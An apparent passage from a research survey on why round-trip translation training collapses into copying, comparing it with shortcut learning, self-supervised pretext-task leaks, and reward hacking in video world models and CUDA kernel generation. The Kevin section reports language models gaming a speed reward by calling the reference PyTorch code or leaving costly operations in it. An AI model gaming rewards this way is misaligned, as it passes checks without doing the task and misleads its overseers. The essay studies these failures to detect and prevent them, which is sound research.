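The most important protection may be that the reward doesn't train the forward step directly. For each sentence, the model writes four translations and then four back-translations of each one. Attia and Fikri say they train the model on the back-translation phase. If GRPO compares only back-translations of the same intermediate, a copied intermediate has no advantage over a real translation, because the two are never in the same group. In that case, the English-to-Dyula direction improves only through weights it shares with the Dyula-to-English direction. This is closer to online back-translation than to the chemistry experiments, where an echo is compared directly with other answers.

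Copying could still spread through the shared weights, as it does in unsupervised translation, but several other features made this less likely. NLLB could already translate, so most intermediates were probably in the right language from the start. It had also learned from real translations to follow its target-language tag. Training was limited to two passes through the 6,000 sentences and used a low learning rate.

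The KL penalty probably mattered less. The researchers updated its reference model every 16 steps, or about 500 times in 8,000 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed but did not keep it close to the original NLLB.

A comparison in the same paper supports this view. Attia and Fikri also trained both models on round trips with ordinary cross-entropy, which has no KL penalty. Average scores rose by about 1.7 points for each model size, so these models did not collapse into copying either. The protection against copying must have come largely from something the two methods shared, such as the starting model or its language tag. Nobody has removed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

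Pretraining, a language tag and a KL penalty did not prevent translation from failing when the researchers changed the reward. In a test on Central Aymara, they replaced chrF++ with BLEURT, a neural network that estimates how similar two sentences are in meaning. The reward for the English reconstructions rose quickly, while the quality of the Aymara translations collapsed. The model had learned to produce English outputs that BLEURT scored too highly, which need not have involved copying.

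Other researchers check the language explicitly. *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation* (2026) describes a system that compares each output directly with its source text, without a round trip. An untranslated copy of the source would score very well on this comparison, so the reward also includes a strict test of whether the output is in the target language. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a related failure in models that reason before they answer. When the reward depended only on answer accuracy, the share of reasoning in the requested language fell to zero. Adding a reward for using the right language fixed this without lowering accuracy.

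### A video that returns because nothing moves

An interactive video world model generates video in response to actions such as moving forward or turning left. *WorldCycle* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains one by having it carry out a series of actions and then undo them in reverse order. The camera should end where it began, so the last frame should match the first, and training doesn't require real video of the journey.

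If the camera takes m steps out and m steps back, the frame after step i should match the frame after step 2m − i. The main reward averages the agreement over all such pairs:

R = average of exp(−α · d(o_i, o_{2m−i}))

Here o_i is the frame after step i, α is a constant, and d measures how far matching points have shifted between two frames. A second reward is computed by repeating the whole journey several times and comparing each repetition with the first.

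A model that ignores every action and keeps showing the first frame would get a perfect score on both rewards. All the frames are identical, so d is 0 for every pair and R is 1. This is the video equivalent of copying, because the model returns its input unchanged at each step. A model could also do this partially, by moving the camera less than the actions require, which leaves less distance over which to make errors.

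Gu and colleagues add two further rewards to prevent such shortcuts. One scores visual quality, which would not catch a frozen scene, since a still image can look very good. The other uses a measure from an earlier system, WorldCompass, to score whether the movement in the video matches the requested actions. A frozen scene should score badly here whenever the action is to move. This movement reward has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the main return reward and 0.5 for the repeated journeys.

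The researchers used the same measure to test the trained model. For short videos with simple actions, accuracy rose from 0.635 to 0.833, and the camera returned closer to its starting point. For combined actions, such as moving forward while turning, accuracy rose from 0.136 to 0.553. A model that had learned to freeze the scene could not have improved this way.

The test is not fully independent because the model was trained on the same measure that later scored it. For the return to the starting point, Gu and colleagues used different programs to match points in training and testing, but both would give a frozen scene a perfect score. In the longest videos, the error at the end fell by almost half, while action accuracy rose only from 0.073 to 0.095. Accuracy was 0.878 in videos two thirds as long, so the drop may be a fault of the measure. Either way, such a low score gives little assurance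 that the camera in the longest videos followed the requested path before returning.

The published experiments remove each of the two return rewards in turn, but none removes only the action reward. Training with only the two return rewards would show whether they lead the model to stop moving.

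## Is copying in a round trip the same thing as shortcut learning?

Copying is shortcut learning in the broad sense, because the model scores well without the ability the score was meant to measure. It differs from the standard example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them. That classifier relies on a correlation in its training pictures and works until it sees pictures where the correlation doesn't hold. Copying needs no such correlation, and it fails at translation from the start. This makes it closer to reward hacking, in which a model gets reward in a way its designers did not intend.

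More training data can help an image classifier that relies on the grass instead of the animal, because new pictures can make the animal the better guide. It won't fix copying in a round trip, because a copy will still score at least as well as a correct translation.

### Recognising cows by grass

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can label them correctly by detecting grass, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Relying on grass can also make a network label an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

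Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by the tests they pass. Some fail even on the training data. Others solve the training data but fail on new data of the same kind, which is overfitting. Shortcuts pass both tests and fail only when conditions change, while the intended solution passes all three. The table applies this to cows and then to copying:

| Rule | Training data | New data of the same kind | Changed conditions |
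|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "cow" if the picture has a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Memorise the training pictures | works | fails | fails |
| Look for grass | works | works | fails |
| Look for the animal | works | works | works |
| Copy the sentence, judged by the round trip | works | works | works |
| Copy the sentence, judged by human translations | fails | fails | fails |

Copying doesn't match the row for grass under either measure. It looks like the intended solution when the measure is the round trip, because a network that copies captions can usually copy news reports or strings of random words too. But copying isn't a solution at all if the output is compared with human translations.

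This difference affects how researchers can detect copying. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing models on data that differ systematically from the training data. Such a test exposes the grass rule, but a copying model would pass it if the researcher still measured the round trip, so the researcher has to use a different measure to detect copying.

Geirhos and colleagues also use the term more loosely than their definition suggests. One of their examples is a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing, although it never learned to play the game under any conditions. Liu and colleagues use the term in this looser sense when they call copying the "easiest shortcut" for back-translation.

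### Several solutions, one preference

Two ideas from this literature, underspecification and simplicity bias, help explain both cases. Underspecification means that several models do equally well in training but behave differently in use. Simplicity bias means that neural networks tend to learn simple functions rather than complex ones. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) credits D'Amour and colleagues with showing that underspecification is common across machine learning, and Shah and colleagues with tracing shortcut learning to simplicity bias. Together, they suggest that training allows several solutions and the network learns the simplest one.

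Round-trip training is underspecified, since translation, copying and a shuffled dictionary can all bring the loss close to zero. But copying is simpler than correct translation and can also have a lower loss.

### Cues that leak the answer

Self-supervised learning resembles both the grass example and copying. It trains a network on labels that a program can generate without human help. Researchers use this training task, called a pretext task, mainly to make the network learn features that are useful for other purposes, such as recognising objects.

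Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, gave a network two square patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second patch came from. Recognising the object in the picture makes this easier. The task is also easy if a line or texture continues from one patch into the next, so the researchers left a gap of half a patch width between the patches and randomly shifted each patch by up to 7 pixels.

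These precautions were not enough, because of a lens defect called chromatic aberration. A lens focuses different colours slightly differently, and in some cameras the green part of the image shrinks towards the centre. The network can therefore use the separation between green and magenta to locate a patch within the photograph. Once it has located both patches, it can work out their relative position without using what they show.

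Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they checked which patches the network treated as similar. Some matching patches had unrelated content but came from the same place in their photographs. To confirm the cause, they trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Removing the green-magenta differences raised the error to 0.321, so colour probably accounted for more than half of the advantage on these images.

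To counter this, they either removed those colour differences or replaced two of the three colour channels with noise. A network pretrained with the second method scored 46.3 on a standard object-detection measure, compared with 39.8 for a similar network without pretraining. With the leak reduced, the pretext task taught the network something useful about objects.

Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured how much damage a leak can do. Their network had to predict whether a small picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The researchers deliberately added a cue to the pictures, either a small arrow or artificial colour fringes, that gave the answer away. They then froze the network and tested whether a simple classifier could use its features to sort unaltered pictures into ten kinds of object:

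| Pictures used for the pretext task | Accuracy without the lens | Accuracy with the lens |
|---|---|---|
| No added cue | 81.8% | not part of this test |
| Arrow | 17.8% | 76.8% |
| Colour fringes | 19.3% | 73.5% |

The "lens" is a second network that makes small changes to each picture before the first network receives it. Training rewards the lens for making the pretext task harder and penalises it for changing the picture too much. Minderer and colleagues assumed that the features a network exploits first are the easiest for the lens to remove, and the results support this. On ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, the lens improved accuracy by 1.8 to 3.7 points across four pretext tasks.

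Like the grass, the arrow is a cue in the data, and removing it forces the network to learn something else. But like a copying model, the network fails at the task the researchers wanted it to learn, even on pictures like those it trained on. In both cases, the training task is only a proxy for that intended task.

The lens would not work against copying, though, because copying uses the whole input, so there is no single cue to remove. If the lens changed a few words of the input and the loss still compared the result with the changed sentence, the model could copy the changed sentence. If the loss compared the result with the original, the lens would act as learned noise. Like other noise, it would discourage exact copying without requiring the model to change language.

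Copying in translation is also easier to rule out beforehand than a shortcut feature, because an English sentence is almost never a correct German translation. Minderer and colleagues point out that any shortcut feature might be useful for some later task. Their lens hides watermarks, but it also changes the eyes and noses of dogs, so they combine features from altered and unaltered pictures to keep what the lens removes.

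### Copying the reference code

Reward hacking is a closer comparison. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the signature of reward hacking as reward that rises while performance on the intended task declines. Similarly, when a model copies during back-translation, its loss falls but its translations score near zero.

In one case the model even copied its input. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained language models to write kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. Each task supplies a working reference program written with PyTorch, a standard software library, and asks for a fast replacement in the lower-level language CUDA. An incorrect kernel earns nothing. A correct one earns

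0.3 + (running time of the reference / running time of the kernel)

A program that calls the reference code gives the right results in about the same time as the reference, so without further checks it scores about 1.3. A correct kernel that does the computation itself but takes twice as long scores 0.8. Such a kernel therefore has to run faster than the reference to beat a copy, much as a correct translation can score worse than a copied sentence.

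In early experiments, Baronio and colleagues often saw DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a fairly small model, hack the reward this way. It copied the reference code, wrapped it in error-handling statements or inherited its method. They explain that reward hacking typically appears when a task is too hard for the model. If the model can't write a correct kernel, hacked kernels are probably the only ones that earn any reward.

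GRPO makes this worse because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts fail and one copy earns 1.3. The copy's advantage is then 3.9, and it would be the same if the copy had earned 0.1. If seven of those failures were instead genuine kernels earning 0.8 each, the copy's advantage would fall to 1.9 and each genuine kernel would have an advantage of 0.8. Training would then reinforce the genuine kernels too.

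Baronio and colleagues switched to a more capable model, QwQ-32B, but the hacking continued. When a task called for merging several operations into one kernel, the model merged only the simple ones and left the expensive ones, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. A stricter format check then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's functional operators. This check resembles the format reward in the chemistry experiments, which rejected answers consisting only of a copied molecule.

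### Does copying come from tasks that are too hard?

A later experiment supports the link between difficulty and hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gave five models three puzzles with deliberate loopholes, with ten games per combination. It varied the difficulty over five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and puzzles, the share of games with a hack rose steadily with difficulty. The models were already trained, so the experiment shows that difficulty encourages hacking but not how training reinforces it.

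Greater ability can make a model more or less likely to exploit a faulty reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier work in which more capable models exploited such a reward more. In its own experiments, models could earn reward by asserting an answer without evidence, but those better at producing checkable evidence did so less often. A plausible reading is that skill at the intended task reduces hacking, while skill at finding loopholes increases it.

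Translation models copied most between English and Gujarati or Kazakh, the pairs they also translated worst. This seems to fit the link between copying and difficulty, but the reason can't be quite the same as in the kernel experiments. A failed kernel gets no credit, whereas cross-entropy gives partial credit for a poor translation if the backward model can recover some of the words from it.

A model can also copy when it can learn the task, since adding a language classifier was enough to make the caption systems of Liu and colleagues translate well. A harder task probably makes copying more likely.

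### The case for a single explanation

These cases could all arise because a network learns the easiest of the solutions that score well. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to the "Principle of Least Effort" in linguistics, according to which speakers shorten words such as "airplane" to "plane". *AI Finds A Way* also groups CycleGAN's hidden code with reward hacking and concludes that such failures can occur in any system that maximises an objective.

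Some remedies also work in both cases. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, and it learned where each shape usually appeared in the picture. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in a picture, could not have taken this shortcut. Separate word lists similarly prevent a translation model from copying whole sentences.

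A single explanation helps researchers look for easy ways of scoring well before training starts. It is less useful for choosing a remedy, because the easy solution can score well for different reasons. *AI Finds A Way* separates faults in the objective from faults in the environment, but the classification depends partly on how the fault is repaired. In a StarCraft II experiment, agents won by leaving the area they were meant to control, which handed their units to the game's built-in program. The researchers changed the boundary, so the paper classes this as a fault in the environment. If they had penalised the agents instead, it would have counted as a fault in the reward. Copying is just as hard to classify, because adding a language classifier changes the objective, while using separate word lists changes what the model can write.

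### Would more data help?

A clearer way to separate the cases is to ask whether more data of the same kind would help. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a formula for when it should. They treat learning as compression, in which a learner chooses the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

cost = L + N × E

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and E is the average number of extra bits per example needed because of the rule's errors.

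Suppose the grass rule has L = 1,000 and E = 0.2, because a few cows stand elsewhere, while the animal rule has L = 5,000 and E = 0. With 10,000 pictures, the grass rule takes 3,000 bits and the animal rule takes 5,000, so the learner uses the grass rule. The two rules take the same number of bits at 20,000 pictures, and beyond that the learner uses the animal rule. With 30,000 pictures, for example, the grass rule takes 7,000 bits and the animal rule still takes 5,000.

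We can apply the formula to a round trip, which Marty and colleagues did not study. Suppose copying has L = 1,000 and E = 0, and translation has L = 5,000. If each sentence contains one choice between two equally likely words, such as "du" and "Sie", a correct translation has E = 1. With 10,000 sentences, copying takes 1,000 bits and translation takes 15,000. More data widens the gap, so with 30,000 sentences copying still takes 1,000 bits but translation takes 35,000.

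Marty and colleagues tested the formula on handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether a digit was above or below five, and the digit's colour gave an easier but less reliable clue. With little data the network relied on colour, and with more it relied on shape. Across the settings they tested, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

More data can also make a network less robust. In another version, each picture carried one of many small watermarks that predicted the answer better than the digit's shape did but took longer to learn. The network relied on shape when data were limited, then switched to the watermarks as the collection grew. Watermarks are unlikely to predict the answer in pictures from other sources, so the network trained on less data was more robust.

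Geirhos and colleagues are more pessimistic about data and write that shortcut opportunities rarely disappear as datasets grow. The formula can explain this. If almost every cow stands on grass, E for the grass rule might be 0.001, and the switch would come only at four million pictures. Adding a few hundred pictures of cows on beaches would help more than adding another million of cows on grass.

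Liu and colleagues suggest that their German system copied less on news than on captions because the news data had more text, although the news system's pretrained decoder may also explain the drop. The formula describes an ideal learner that always finds the best-scoring rule, while the result of real training depends on where the model starts. More text can help a model align two languages before back-translation begins, which makes it more likely to start by translating, even though the extra text doesn't make translation score better than copying.

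The table compares the four cases:

| Shortcut | Can the intended solution score better? | Would more data of the same kind help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass for cows | Yes, if some cows stand elsewhere | Yes, but possibly only in huge amounts | Pictures of cows in other places |
| Lens colours for patch positions | Only where the colours are unclear | Probably little | Removing the colour cue |
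| Copied reference code | Yes, with a kernel faster than the reference | Little, if the model can't solve such tasks | A stronger model and stricter checks |
| Copied sentences | No | Not through the loss | Controlling the language of the intermediate |

The kernel experiments show why the second column isn't enough by itself. A kernel that runs twice as fast as the reference scores 2.3, compared with 1.3 for a copy, but a model that never writes a faster kernel can't learn from that higher score. Baronio and colleagues found that training needed a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In round-trip translation, even a perfect translation scores no better than a copied sentence, so the objective or the model's design has to change.

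### Can "easiest" be defined in advance?

If "easiest" only means whatever the network learned, the single explanation is true by definition and predicts nothing. It needs a measure of ease that researchers can calculate before training.

Researchers have not agreed on what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (its correlation with the right answer) from its availability (how easily a network can extract and use it). Predictivity has a simple formula, but availability is "much harder to uniquely define mathematically". Earlier studies have equated simple features with low frequencies, short computer programs, or whatever a linear classifier can read from an untrained network. These definitions may rank the same two features differently.

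The ranking can also change with the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. A network with the usual activation function (the formula that each unit applies to its input) relied mostly on the digit. Changing only this function could make the network rely more on either the digit or the photograph, although with enough training it still relied mainly on simple features.

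Starting weights also matter. In Kim and colleagues' round trips between lowercase and uppercase letters, changing only the starting embeddings made copying much more common. No one could have predicted this from a ranking based on the task alone.

Marty and colleagues come closest to a usable measure. They define a simple rule as one that a network learns from few examples. They shuffle every feature except one, train a network on the result, and add up its extra errors on new examples until it has learned the rule. This measure accounts for the network's architecture and starting weights. But researchers have to know the candidate features and be able to separate them, which was possible with coloured digits because the researchers had added the colours themselves. They could not have measured how easy chromatic aberration is to use before suspecting that it mattered.

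Copying is an unusual shortcut because researchers can identify it before training. A researcher could train the same network once on copied sentences and once on translated ones, and compare how quickly it learns each. This test would require some translated sentence pairs, and it would not show how copies build up when a model trains on its own output.

Checking whether copying scores well is much simpler. Geirhos and colleagues recommend testing baselines that lack the intended ability to see whether they do surprisingly well. For a round trip, the baseline returns every sentence unchanged in both directions. It needs no training, and its round-trip BLEU score is 100.
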